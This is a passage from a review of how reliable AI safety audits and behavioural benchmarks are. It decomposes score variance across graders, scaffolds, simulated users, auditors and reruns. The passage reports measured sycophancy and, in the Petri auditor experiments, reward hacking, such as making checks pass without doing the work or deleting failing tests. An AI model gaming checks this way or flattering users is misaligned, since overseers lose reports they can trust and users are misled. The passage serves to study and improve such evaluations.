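| Item by grader | 12.8% | 29.7% |
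| Repetition | 9.1% | 31.4% |
| Graders' overall tendencies | 1.7% | 20.7% |

The graders chose A at very different rates. Depending on the settings, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it in 5% to 15% of the comparisons, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 55% to 71%. Messing argues that the average of such incompatible answers isn't a meaningful target, and that researchers should fix the scoring rather than widen the confidence interval.

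Some related studies separate fewer sources of variance. According to Messing, Haase and colleagues (2026) attribute 41% of the variance in creative tasks to the choice of model, 36% to the prompt and between 10% and 34% to variation within a model. Wang (2025) separates noise in a model's predictions from noise due to the choice of questions. Neither study estimates interactions, which were among the largest components in Messing's experiments. Camuffo and colleagues (2026) come closer to Messing's approach. Their protocol, based on generalizability theory, covers five sources of variance in text labeling for business strategy research. They found that design choices could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

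### One safety score from four benchmarks

People who use audits usually want to compare models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* tests whether a model would keep its position relative to others if the evaluator chose a different benchmark or a different scaffold, the software that organizes a model's calls. The study ran six models on four benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and the refusal of harmless requests. Each model answered the questions in four ways:

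- directly;
- in a loop of reasoning and simple tool use;
- with a second instance of the model criticizing the first answer;
- through "map-reduce", which splits a question into subtasks and merges the results.

After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance in individual outcomes, the model 1.5% and the scaffold 0.5%. Another 77.6% mixes differences between questions with chance, because no model answered the same question twice under the same conditions. Scaffolds can still do harm, but their opposite effects partly cancel in the average. Map-reduce lowered scores on the truthfulness benchmark by 19 percentage points and raised them on the refusal benchmark by 7. On the sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

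The reliability analysis uses only five of the six models because Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered 2,000 sycophancy questions meant for Gemini 3 Pro, and excluding those answers left a gap in the design. The coefficient of 0.251 given earlier treats models, scaffolds and benchmarks as random. The estimated variance between models is 0.00069, a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. The coefficient then implies an error of about 4.5 points in a model's overall score, which is larger than the typical difference between models that the score is supposed to detect.

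The coefficient is low mainly because of the model-by-benchmark interaction, which makes up 58.8% of the random variance in this analysis. That figure appears to leave out the benchmarks' differences in overall difficulty, which don't affect how models rank. The interaction can affect rankings, because a model that resists social bias may still flatter users, and averaging over four benchmarks still leaves a quarter of the interaction variance. That remainder counts as error only if the average is supposed to represent safety in general, so the low coefficient counts against the composite score but not against the four separate scores.

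The study computed the coefficient's 95% interval, 0 to 0.879, by repeatedly drawing five models at random from the five, allowing repeats, and recalculating the coefficient each time. A draw contains only 3.4 different models on average. Opus 4.6 gave safe answers 80.5% of the time, while the other four models were between 66.8% and 70.5%. About a third of the draws leave Opus out, and the safe-answer rates of the remaining models differ little, which probably explains much of the interval's width.

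The composite score could therefore be nearly useless or quite reliable, and the data can't show which. The estimated coefficient also depends on the analysis. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that can include all six models, and 0.00 on the data before exclusions, and all three intervals include zero. Testing more models would narrow the interval, but raising the coefficient would require more benchmarks or scaffolds. With 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds, the projected coefficient is 0.51.

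### Five ways to ask what a model prefers

Switching benchmarks changes both the topic and the way of testing it. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the topics fixed and varied only the way of asking. The study concerns AI welfare research, in which researchers ask models which outcomes they would prefer for themselves. It covers 15 outcomes, including shutdown, repetitive work and the loss of memory between conversations. Eight models responded to five instruments, or prompt formats, five times each, giving 11,400 scored responses. The instruments asked the model to:

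- choose between two outcomes;
- predict its own choice;
- collect points until a stated cost became too high, with the cost graded in numbers;
- do the same with the cost graded in words;
- state an exchange rate between outcomes.

The study measures a model's profile, meaning how the model orders the 15 outcomes. The part of the profile that persists across instruments, the model-by-outcome component, has a variance of 0.028. The part that changes with the instrument, the model-by-instrument-by-outcome component, has a variance of 0.196. Hung's headline figure of 87.6% is the changing part's share of these two components alone, 0.196 / (0.196 + 0.028). Of the total variance, the changing part makes up 18.6%, the persistent part 2.7%, and variation between repetitions, the largest component, 31.1%.

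Estimation noise can produce a positive ratio even if the instruments all measure the same thing. Hung therefore simulated 200 studies with no instrument effect. Their ratios averaged 27.8%, and none exceeded 44.2%, so noise alone is unlikely to explain a ratio of 87.6%.

With five instruments and five repetitions, the generalizability coefficient for a profile is

0.028 / (0.028 + 0.196/5 + 0.328/25) = 0.35

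Doubling the repetitions would raise the coefficient only to 0.38, but doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.52. Hung projects that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments. That projection assumes that new instruments would resemble a random draw from the same universe as the existing five. Those five are far from independent. Choosing and predicting a choice gave almost identical orderings (a correlation of 0.99), and the two cost scales also agreed well (0.86). The choices had a correlation of only 0.01 with the numerical scale and −0.29 with the verbal one. Hung acknowledges that the negative correlation could come from a reversed scale.

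The headline figure comes from a balanced analysis of only five models, which excludes Claude, Llama and Hermes because too many of their responses could not be scored. Claude refused 18.4% of the requests. The figure also averages over topics that varied widely. The coefficient across instruments was 0.89 for models' attitudes to human oversight, but zero for four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights.

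Hung's result may seem to conflict with Messing's small wording components because the percentages have different denominators and the studies changed the prompts to very different degrees. Messing paraphrased one instruction, whereas Hung used instruments that elicit a choice, a threshold or a rate. *Safety Under Scaffolding* made an intermediate change by turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, and scores on the social bias, sycophancy and MMLU questions moved by about 5 to 20 percentage points. An estimate for "wording" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how different the wordings were.

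In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten survey questions about values to 12 models. They repeated one prompt with ten seeds and separately tried 30 system prompts in three tones. For 49 of the 117 usable model-question pairs, the sum of the standard deviations due to seed and wording exceeded the spread between models. This sum overstates the combined noise, although the study also understates seed variation for some hosted models. Because the study varied seeds under only one prompt, it can't show whether some wordings make answers less stable than others.

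### Brand recommendations

*The Dice Roll Method* applies generalizability theory to a commercial audit that counts the brands models recommend. Its author is affiliated with a company that uses the protocol in a product. In the main data set, three models each answered 250 questions five times. The analysis separates the variance into only two components. Differences between model-question combinations account for 83.8%, and variation between repeated answers accounts for the other 16.2%. The reliability coefficient is 0.84 for a single answer and 0.96 for the average of five.

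A smaller data set contains ten answers from Gemini to each of five versions of one question about gifts. Here the coefficient for five answers is only 0.27, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.52. Repeated answers vary about as much as in the main data set, with a variance of 0.082 compared with 0.080. But the variance between the items being compared falls from 0.414 to 0.006, because the five versions draw similar numbers of brands. The high coefficient in the main data set therefore shows that five answers are enough to distinguish very different questions, but it doesn't show that five are enough to compare two wordings of the same question. These figures come from the corrected version of the paper, which withdrew the original reliability results because they came from synthetic data.

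In a second commercial audit, *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, Żatuchin (2026) analyzed 12,933 responses about 20 brands in eight languages. Query language accounted for 26.5% of the variance in sentiment scores, but only 5.1% after he removed English. Of the eight languages, only English appears in the documented sentiment training data of the classifier that scored the responses. The language component may therefore partly reflect the classifier rather than the responses, and a design with one classifier can't separate the two.

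### What single-turn designs leave out

The factorial experiments in the table below all score single-turn answers. Some scaffolds in *Safety Under Scaffolding* make several internal calls, but no user replies to the model. None of these experiments is a generalizability study of multi-turn audits, and none estimates the variance due to the conversation path. Messing outlines an extension in which the expected score at each turn depends on the conversation so far, but does not fit it to data. The variation between repetitions in these studies is also a poor guide to variation between multi-turn rollouts, because early differences can carry forward into later turns.

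None of the experiments collects repeated answers from the target and has several graders score each one. Messing's safety experiment repeats the grading of fixed answers, while his MMLU experiment repeats the answers but needs no grader. The experiments therefore don't provide a joint estimate of how much of an audit score's variance comes from the target's sampling and how much from disagreement over the grading.

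| Study | Conditions varied | Largest component |
|---|---|---|
| Messing, safety verdicts | Response, grader, grading instruction, temperature, repetition | Response by grader, 43.9% |
| Messing, MMLU | Question, model, wording, temperature, repetition | Question difficulty, 43.4% |
| Messing, political ratings | Text, grader, grading instruction, temperature, repetition | Differences between texts, 72.4% |
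| Messing, political comparisons | Pair of texts, grader, grading instruction, temperature, repetition | Repetition, 31.4% |
| *Safety Under Scaffolding*, individual outcomes | Model, scaffold, benchmark | Benchmark, 15.1%, apart from the 77.6% left unexplained |
| *Safety Under Scaffolding*, reliability analysis | Model, scaffold, benchmark | Model by benchmark, 58.8% |
| Hung, AI preferences | Model, instrument, outcome, repetition | Repetition, 31.1% |
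| *The Dice Roll Method*, 250 questions (commercial) | Model-question combination, repetition | Model-question combination, 83.8% |
| *The Dice Roll Method*, one question in five versions (commercial) | Version, repetition | Repetition, 93.3% |

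## Studies that rerun the same audit: sampling seed and conversation path

Rerunning a multi-turn audit with nothing changed measures the variation between rollouts, which the single-turn experiments leave out. Three studies from 2026 do this: a sycophancy audit, a test of whether models stay in character, and a commercial audit of product recommendations.

### Three runs of a sycophancy audit

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 500 scenarios that test for sycophancy and for the opposite fault, coldness, in which a model ignores or misrepresents what the user has shared about their feelings and situation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash plays the user, following a written plan but reacting to what the target writes. Each conversation has ten turns, five from each side. GLM-5.3-Flash then grades the transcript from 1 to 4, and any score above 1 is a fail.

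The rerun study used 100 scenarios of each kind and ran each one three times with three targets: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. The coldness scenarios used a system prompt that stresses accuracy, which makes coldness more common.

| | Sycophancy | Coldness |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between a target's highest and lowest fail rate | 3 to 5 points | 4 to 11 points |
| Scenarios with the same verdict all three times | 49% to 62% | 52% to 83% |
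| Pairs of rollouts with different verdicts | 29% | 23% |

The three targets also ranked in the same order every time. This is unsurprising, because their sycophancy rates on the full benchmark are 42%, 55% and 64%, far enough apart that a few points of noise would seldom change the order.

### Why unstable scenarios give a stable average

A fail rate can hold steady while individual verdicts change because the changes go in both directions. Suppose scenario i has its own probability pᵢ of failing, and every rollout is an independent draw. The variance of one verdict is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the variance of the fail rate over n scenarios is

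Var(fail rate) = (1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = [average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / n

Three runs are too few to estimate each pᵢ, but the formula needs only the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the share of unanimous scenarios supplies it. Three rollouts all fail with probability p³ and all pass with probability (1 − p)³, and

p³ + (1 − p)³ = 1 − 3p(1 − p)

If U is the share of scenarios with the same verdict all three times, the average of p(1 − p) is therefore (1 − U)/3. For the least stable target, U is 0.49, so the average is 0.17 and the standard deviation over 100 scenarios is √(0.17/100), or 4.1 percentage points. For the most stable target, U is 0.62 and the standard deviation is 3.6 points. Pulipaka and colleagues predict the same range, 3.6 to 4.1 points, and the same steps give their prediction of 2.4 to 4.0 points for coldness.

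In the least stable case, the verdict changes between one run and the next for about 34 of the 100 scenarios. On average, 17 go from pass to fail and 17 from fail to pass. The fail rate changes only by the difference between these two counts, which is typically about √34, or 6 scenarios.

The observed rates fit this fairly well. With a standard deviation of about 4 points, the highest and lowest of three repeats should differ by 6 or 7 points on average, and the sycophancy rates differed by 3 to 5. The poorest fit is DeepSeek on coldness, where fail rates of 11%, 15% and 22% have a standard deviation of 5.6 points, more than the model predicts for any target. But if the true standard deviation were 4 points, a spread of 11 points or more would occur about one time in eight, so one such spread among the six combinations of target and fault is not surprising. With only three repeats, though,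 this is a weak test, and some extra variance could easily go undetected.

The formula assumes independent draws, so it would leave out variance from anything that affects many scenarios at once, such as an unannounced change to a hosted model. Averaging over scenarios does not reduce a shared shift of this kind. The formula also applies only to reruns of the same 100 scenarios, and the fail rate would vary more with a fresh set.

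The same numbers imply that rerunning contributes roughly 0.13 to 0.17 to the variance of a pass/fail verdict for sycophancy. That variance can't exceed 0.25, so rerunning accounts for at least about half of the variance in a single target's verdicts. Lasting differences between scenarios account for the rest. In the score equation for an audit, the rerun part corresponds to the rollout component plus any inconsistency in the grader.

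That share depends on how often the targets fail. If every scenario had a 1% chance of failure in each run, 97% would be unanimous over three runs. Pulipaka and colleagues chose scenarios that provoke failures. They wrote two candidates for each slot and, if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed on only one, kept that one. In an audit for a rare behavior, each scenario's results would look much more stable across runs, although the few positive findings could still be hard to reproduce.

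### How the conversations drift apart

Verdicts are weak evidence of whether the conversations themselves were alike. Pulipaka and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare pairs of transcripts with the same scenario and target and assign each pair to one of four classes. Three rollouts per scenario and target make three pairs, for a total of 1,800, and Gemini produced usable labels for 1,797 of them.

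- **Convergent:** the same conversation with the same details and behavior, differing only in wording.
- **Surface drift:** the same turns and behavior, but with different small examples or small talk, or in a different order.
- **Trajectory drift:** the conversation takes a different path, with other facts or requests coming up, but the target behaves the same on the point being tested.
- **Outcome drift:** the target's behavior on that point differs, for instance because it keeps its position in one rollout and abandons it in the other. A pair goes here whether or not the path also differs.

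Only 2% of the pairs were convergent. Among the sycophancy pairs, 35% showed trajectory drift and 38% showed outcome drift. Among the coldness pairs, 62% showed trajectory drift and 24% showed outcome drift. Most of the remaining pairs showed surface drift.

For each pair, Gemini also named the turn at which the two rollouts first diverged. The median was turn 2 for surface drift and turn 3 for trajectory and outcome drift, and the means were 2.6, 3.3 and 4.2, respectively. Turn 3 is the user's second message, so the typical pair had split by the time the simulated user responded to the target's first reply. Pulipaka and colleagues interpret the late split in outcome-drift pairs as a sign that small differences accumulate until they change borderline behavior. But the classes may not be comparable. Surface-drift pairs contain only small differences, which start early, and a reader may pass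 over the same kind of differences in an outcome-drift pair and point to the turn where the behavior changed.

Gemini attributed the divergence to the simulated user in 69% of pairs, to the target in 21% and to both in 10%. This suggests that much of the variation in an automated audit comes from the simulated user, but it is weak evidence about causes. The transcripts show which side first said something noticeably different, but not why. If the target's first reply is slightly warmer in one rollout and the user then raises a new topic, the new topic is the more visible change, even if the warmer reply prompted it. Gemini 3.8 Flash was also one of the three targets, so in a third of the pairs it was judging whether the divergence came from itself or another model.

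The labels also fit the grader's verdicts poorly. The verdict changed in 37% of sycophancy pairs labeled outcome drift and in 25% of those labeled as having the same behavior. For coldness, the figures were 25% and 22%. Given the size of each class, about half of the changed sycophancy verdicts and about three-quarters of the changed coldness verdicts came from pairs that Gemini labeled as having no relevant change in behavior. Either Gemini missed real differences or the grader scored equivalent behavior differently. Grading each transcript several times would help distinguish these explanations.

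Most of the sycophancy appears after the conversations have had time to diverge. For each failure, the grader quotes the sentence that shows it best. Only 6% of these sentences are in the target's first reply, while 31% are in the fifth. Some failures begin earlier than these figures suggest, because the clearest sentence isn't always the first sign of the failure. But rerunning only the opening exchange would still miss most of the behavior the audit measures.

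### Reruns of persona tests

In *AgentPersonaBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found stable averages but unstable items. Their benchmark gives a model a detailed persona and tests whether the model stays in character. For example, a model playing a vegan has to order dinner without anyone mentioning veganism. Some tasks are conversations in which a partner tempts the model out of character, and others involve a survey, a website or a desktop program. The team ran GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna three times on all 2,460 tasks.

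The standard deviation of a model's pass rate over the three repeats was at most 2.0 points on any type of task. Cohen's kappa measures how much the runs agree on individual tasks beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.46 and 0.47 for the two models in chat, but between 0.63 and 0.75 for web and desktop tasks.

When the repeats are interchangeable, kappa has a useful second meaning. If task i passes with probability pᵢ and the average pass rate is p̄, then

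κ = 1 − [average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

Rerunning the same task accounts for about 53% of the variance in single verdicts in chat and 25% to 37% in the web and desktop tasks. The rest comes from lasting differences between tasks. The chat figure is close to the minimum of about half in the sycophancy audit, although the behavior, models and graders were different.

The averages are steadier here mainly because there are more tasks. With 565 chat tasks and the reported kappas, the formula for the fail rate predicts a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The observed values were lower, at 0.7 and 0.4, but an estimate from three repeats is very imprecise.

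Huang and colleagues attribute the lower agreement in chat to the unscripted partner, but the grading may also contribute. A program can check which dish is in a shopping cart, while open-ended dialogue needs a language model as grader, so differences between repeats include that grader's random variation. The result therefore doesn't show that conversation alone makes chat less stable.

The share also varies in language models. Engineers at Indeed, the job-search company, estimated the equivalent of kappa for small models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, and got values from about 0 to 0.9.

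### Overlap between reruns, turn by turn

A commercial audit shows most clearly how conversations diverge over time. In *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), who work for a marketing firm, study which brands models recommend. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played a buyer who asked GPT-5.4 mini for advice over four turns. They reran each of ten opening prompts 15 times and compared the websites that GPT-5.4 mini retrieved. Their measure, the Jaccard overlap, is the number of sites that two runs share divided by the number of distinct sites across both runs.

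| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap | 0.387 | 0.187 | 0.084 | 0.093 |
| Sites in common if each run retrieved ten | 5.6 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The opening prompt was fixed, so the overlap at turn 1 reflects variation in the target and its search results. From turn 2 onward, the buyer's questions also differ. If one buyer asks about price and another about customer support, even a perfectly consistent target should search different sites. The fall in overlap from 0.387 to 0.093 therefore shows how quickly the conversations diverge, but it is not evidence that the target becomes less consistent.

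Jack and colleagues compare their average overlap of 0.263 with an overlap of 0.50 to 0.61 for single questions. The single-question figures come from *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), which measured overlap in recommended brands rather than retrieved sites, so part of the gap reflects the different measure. The decline from turn to turn is better evidence because it was measured the same way throughout.

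Reruns can also look less stable when the measure captures more detail, even without a conversation. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) repeated single shopping queries and found that the products ChatGPT recommended had an average overlap of 0.178, compared with 0.287 for Gemini and 0.421 for Google's AI Overview. The answers switched between naming some product or brand and naming none in only 11% to 13% of queries. Similarly, a behavioral audit can give the same pass/fail verdict to two quite different transcripts.

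### Why temperature zero does not make a hosted model repeatable

Hosted models' outputs vary even at temperature zero because rounding depends on the other requests a server is handling. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch of requests, but that fixing the sampling seed doesn't help when the batch changes. To prevent this variation, the provider would need software that gives each request the same result in any batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that the variation affects final answers and generated code as well as wording.

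Caching is another source of variance in multi-turn audits. Servers often cache intermediate results for the earlier part of a conversation to avoid recomputing them at every turn. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied the effect of reusing this cache, sending requests one at a time so that batching could not vary. Reuse changes how many tokens the server processes in one pass, which changes the rounding, so the same conversation can diverge with and without the cache. An outside auditor usually can't control whether the server reuses it.

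Numerical differences matter at ordinary temperatures too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across chips, batch sizes and models. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly changed, but those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly. An audit in which the target could plausibly act in more than one way is likely to produce these mid-range probabilities at the points that matter most.

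How much these factors change a score depends on the setup. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which changing only the software that runs the model moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) runs models at temperature zero under 12 configurations and reports the standard deviation of their accuracy.

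Small numerical differences are more likely to affect a long conversation than a short one. If they changed one token in 10,000 (an invented rate), a 5,000-token conversation would have a 39% chance of containing at least one changed token. Many of these changes would only substitute a harmless synonym, but some could redirect the conversation.

Even perfect repeatability would not solve the sampling problem. Suppose a target has a 40% chance of endorsing the café plan at its normal temperature. If runs at temperature zero were fully repeatable, the target would endorse the plan either every time or never. The variance between reruns would be zero, but the audit would not measure the 40% rate that users encounter.

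### Studies that start from a shared history

All three rerun studies vary the sampling seed and the conversation path together, so they estimate only the total variance between rollouts, often with grading noise included. Separating the two sources requires the branching experiment described earlier. Several studies from 2026 reuse part of a conversation, but for other purposes.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether a model's own earlier replies affect its final answer. They took finished conversations in which users had revealed a task piece by piece, replaced one of the model's replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model rewrite its later replies to the recorded user messages. In 63.7% of 237 conversations, at least one such replacement improved the result. On average, the replacement made no difference at 57.6% of the positions they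 tried.

The 63.7% comes from conversations picked because the model did worse in them than when it received the whole task at once, so it doesn't apply to conversations in general. Replaying the user's messages also prevents the user from reacting to the changed reply. An adaptive auditor does react, so an early difference can also spread through the auditor's messages. By Gemini's reading of the sycophancy transcripts, most of the visible divergence begins on the user's side.

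Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, varied the preceding message by changing the model that wrote it. One version of Llama hedged in 34% of its replies to a copy of itself but in 16% of its replies to certain other versions. This is an effect of the conversation path, but changing the partner model alters the path more than an ordinary rerun would.

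*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 490 scenarios in which users' requirements change during a conversation, comes closest to the branching design. One of its tests replays frozen user messages. Another freezes everything up to the last turn and has the model write only its final answer. Sampling that final answer many times would isolate the sampling noise of the last turn. To estimate the share of the variance due to the conversation path, a researcher would also need many naturally occurring prefixes for the same scenario and target.

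*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) creates several continuations from a shared prefix to find more kinds of behavior with less computation. A language model chooses where to branch, and the method favors user messages that differ from one another. Both steps help uncover rare failures, but they would exaggerate the variance after the branch, because user messages in ordinary reruns aren't chosen to differ.

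## Experiments that change the auditor or the wording of the probe

Rerunning an audit with the same auditor model and scenario text can't show how much the score depends on either. The experiments in this section keep the target fixed and change the auditor, the auditor's background material, or the wording of the probe.

### Two auditors with the same instructions

The most direct test of the auditor's influence in Petri comes from *Audit tools of the trade*. Two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, each audited two targets, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.5, as coding agents. The researchers wrote one short scenario for each of three behaviors:

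- **Reward hacking:** making a project's checks report success without doing the work they are meant to check.
- **Sycophancy:** endorsing a defective code change under pressure from the user.
- **Harmful compliance:** building something harmful because the request looks like part of an ordinary task.

They ran 20 rollouts of each combination, with up to 60 auditor turns per rollout, and averaged three graders' scores on Petri's ten-point scale. The table shows the results when the auditors had only the scenario and Petri's standard instructions.

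| Behavior and target | GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor | Grok 4.5 as auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, DeepSeek | 1.68 | 3.85 |
| Reward hacking, Grok | 1.70 | 4.78 |
| Sycophancy, DeepSeek | 5.70 | 7.40 |
| Sycophancy, Grok | 3.35 | 2.35 |
| Harmful compliance, DeepSeek | Blocked | 7.73 |
| Harmful compliance, Grok | Blocked | 6.47 |

DeepSeek hardly ever reward hacks according to one auditor but does so fairly often according to the other, and the 95% intervals for its two scores (1.23 to 2.22 and 2.80 to 4.90) don't overlap. Grok as auditor also drew more reward hacking from the other target, so most of the auditor's effect here is an increase for both targets. This changes their absolute scores but would have little effect on their ranking.

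The sycophancy scores follow a different pattern. Changing the auditor from GPT-5.6 to Grok raised DeepSeek's score by 1.70 points and lowered Grok's by 1.00. The average rose by only 0.35, but the gap between the two targets grew from 2.35 points to 5.05. The intervals for the four scores imply a standard error of about 0.9 for this 2.70-point increase, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This is an auditor-by-model interaction, so the choice of auditor affects comparisons between models.

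Two auditors and one scenario per behavior are too few to estimate how much auditors differ in general. Grok also audited itself in one of the four pairs. If an auditor treats its own model differently, this design can't separate that effect from general differences between the auditors.

Some of the variation came from failed audits. GPT-5.6's safeguards flagged its harmful-compliance audits as a possible cybersecurity risk and blocked them, which left only one auditor for that behavior. In one sycophancy rollout, Grok wrote its tool calls as plain text, so no audit took place, but the rollout still received the lowest possible score, which would normally indicate good behavior. Without that rollout, DeepSeek's average under Grok would have been about 7.7 instead of 7.40.

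### What the auditor has read

The same researchers also varied the material available to the auditor while keeping the scenario text the same. In one condition, the auditor could browse a real codebase for inspiration. In another, it could read transcripts of the target's behavior on a related benchmark and the abstract of the paper that introduced that benchmark.

| Reward hacking: auditor and target | No material | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
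|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek | 1.68 | 1.43 | 4.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok | 1.70 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Grok and DeepSeek | 3.85 | 1.78 | 7.02 |
| Grok and Grok | 4.78 | 1.32 | 9.07 |

The transcripts raised all four scores by 3 to 4.5 points. The codebase lowered both scores under the Grok auditor, while the GPT-5.6 scores were already too low to fall much further.

Most of the increase remained in repeat audits where the auditor saw only the abstract, not the transcripts. The abstract describes tasks in which the written specification contradicts the tests, so the target can only pass by cheating. It also mentions ways to cheat, such as deleting the failing tests. The auditor may therefore have learned how to design tasks that better elicit cheating, rather than learning this particular target's weaknesses from the transcripts. The transcripts seemed to add a small further increase,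 mainly when Grok was the target.

The increase also did not recur under a different framing of reward hacking. The researchers ran five scenarios from *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) four times each per combination, and the transcripts and abstract made no difference. These scenarios already include instructions for the auditor to set up an impossible test and forbid the target to change it, which probably explains why the abstract had no effect. An auditor's background knowledge probably matters most when the auditor has to design the test.

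The lower scores with a codebase were more robust. They recurred in three of the four pairs under the new scenarios, although the auditors now had a library of codebases instead of one. The researchers suggest that the codebase may restrict the auditor's creativity, or that a realistic project may make the target less willing to cheat. Realism scores partly support the second explanation, although the three graders barely agreed on them. Without the codebase, Grok's reward-hacking audits scored lower for realism than GPT-5.6's (6.3 and 6.8, compared with 8.3 and 8.6), and their scores rose with it. But the GPT-5.6 audits that used transcripts still scored 7.7 and 7.9 for realism while eliciting much more reward hacking, so realism can't be the whole explanation.

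Kissane and colleagues themselves found no such drop. When they gave a Claude Sonnet 4.5 auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, a grader shown one audit and one real conversation mistook the audit for the real one 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. Reward hacking by Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't change significantly. The auditor, target and grading scale all differed from those in *Audit tools of the trade*, so it's unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

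With GPT-5.6 as the auditor, the codebase lowered DeepSeek's sycophancy score from 5.70 to 4.10 and raised Grok's from 3.35 to 5.00, which reversed their order. The average effect of added material on sycophancy was not statistically significant (p = 0.095), but the effect differed significantly between auditor-target pairs (p = 0.001).

### Swapping the simulated user

A Petri auditor designs much of the test. In the sycophancy audit by Pulipaka and colleagues, the simulated user follows a written plan for each of its five messages, so changing the model that plays the user should affect the results less than changing a Petri auditor would. To check this, they tested every pairing of three simulated users and three targets on 100 sycophancy scenarios and 100 coldness scenarios.

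| Fail rate | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as user | Gemma-4-26B as user | GPT-6 Astra as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42% | 38% | 42% |
| Sycophancy, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67% | 70% | 72% |
| Sycophancy, GLM 5.3 | 57% | 62% | 64% |
| Coldness, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17% | 25% | 42% |
| Coldness, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40% | 54% | 63% |
| Coldness, GLM 5.3 | 10% | 12% | 31% |

Sycophancy rates hardly changed, while coldness rates rose by 21 to 25 points between the first simulated user and the last. Applying the mean-square method from the theory section to these rates gives the following standard deviations, in percentage points:

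| Source of variation | Sycophancy | Coldness |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 14.8 | 17.7 |
| Simulated users | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Left over | 2.6 | 3.4 |

Three simulated users give only rough estimates, but the simulated-user component, as a standard deviation, is close to zero for one behavior and more than half the size of the target component for the other, even though the targets, simulated users and grader were the same. A facet that makes little difference for one behavior may therefore matter for another.

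The leftover variation is no larger than reruns alone would produce, so there is no sign that particular pairings of simulated user and target shifted the results. The targets rank in the same order with all three users, so a developer could use any of them to rank these models on coldness. But with a limit of, say, 30%, DeepSeek would pass with two of the users and fail with the third.

Pulipaka and colleagues looked for the cause in 28 scenarios where DeepSeek passed with the weakest user and failed with the strongest. GPT-6 Astra raised the personal stakes, for instance by inserting an accusation of malice into a factual question. It also returned to painful feelings over several turns, so a detached target failed repeatedly. The weakest user asked cleaner analytical questions. Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that their standard coldness rates are probably too low. That is true if real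 users resemble GPT-6 Astra more than DeepSeek, but this experiment doesn't test whether they do.

The simulated user in TurnFlow, the benchmark of changing requirements, has even less freedom. Fixed rules decide the user's next move, such as correcting the target or supplying a missing fact, and a language model only interprets the target's replies and words the messages. Chen and colleagues tried three models in this role with four targets on 100 scenarios. No target's pass rate changed by more than 4 points, which is about what reruns of 100 scenarios could produce, and the order of the targets stayed the same. These results fit the idea that an auditor matters less when it has fewer decisions to make, although the studies also differ in what they measure.

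Recording one conversation and replaying the user's messages to every target would remove the auditor's variation, but it creates a bias. Chen and colleagues took pairs of models in which one had passed a scenario and the other had failed. Replaying the user messages from the passing model's conversation to the failing model turned 45.8% of the failures into passes, and the reverse swap turned 54.2% of the passes into failures. Replaying the user messages from a model's own earlier conversation changed only 3.6% of verdicts. The swapped messages had been written in response to another model's replies, and they seem to have made the target more likely to receive that model's verdict.

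The choice of simulated user also affects measures of ability. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the customer service agent on 115 retail tasks and changed the model playing the customer. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each rate is an average of three runs, with standard deviations of 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points between runs, so the largest gap is probably real.

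People also played the customer in 18 of the tasks. GPT-4o's success rate on these tasks was 50.6% with American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Results therefore vary among human users too, and a single simulated user can't represent them all.

The comparison between people and simulated users is harder to interpret because the simulated results determined which tasks counted as hardest. Seshadri and colleagues put a task in that group if all five simulated runs failed. They report that simulation underestimates success on these tasks, since GPT-4o succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. But a task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of these tasks would also have looked easier in a second set of simulated runs.

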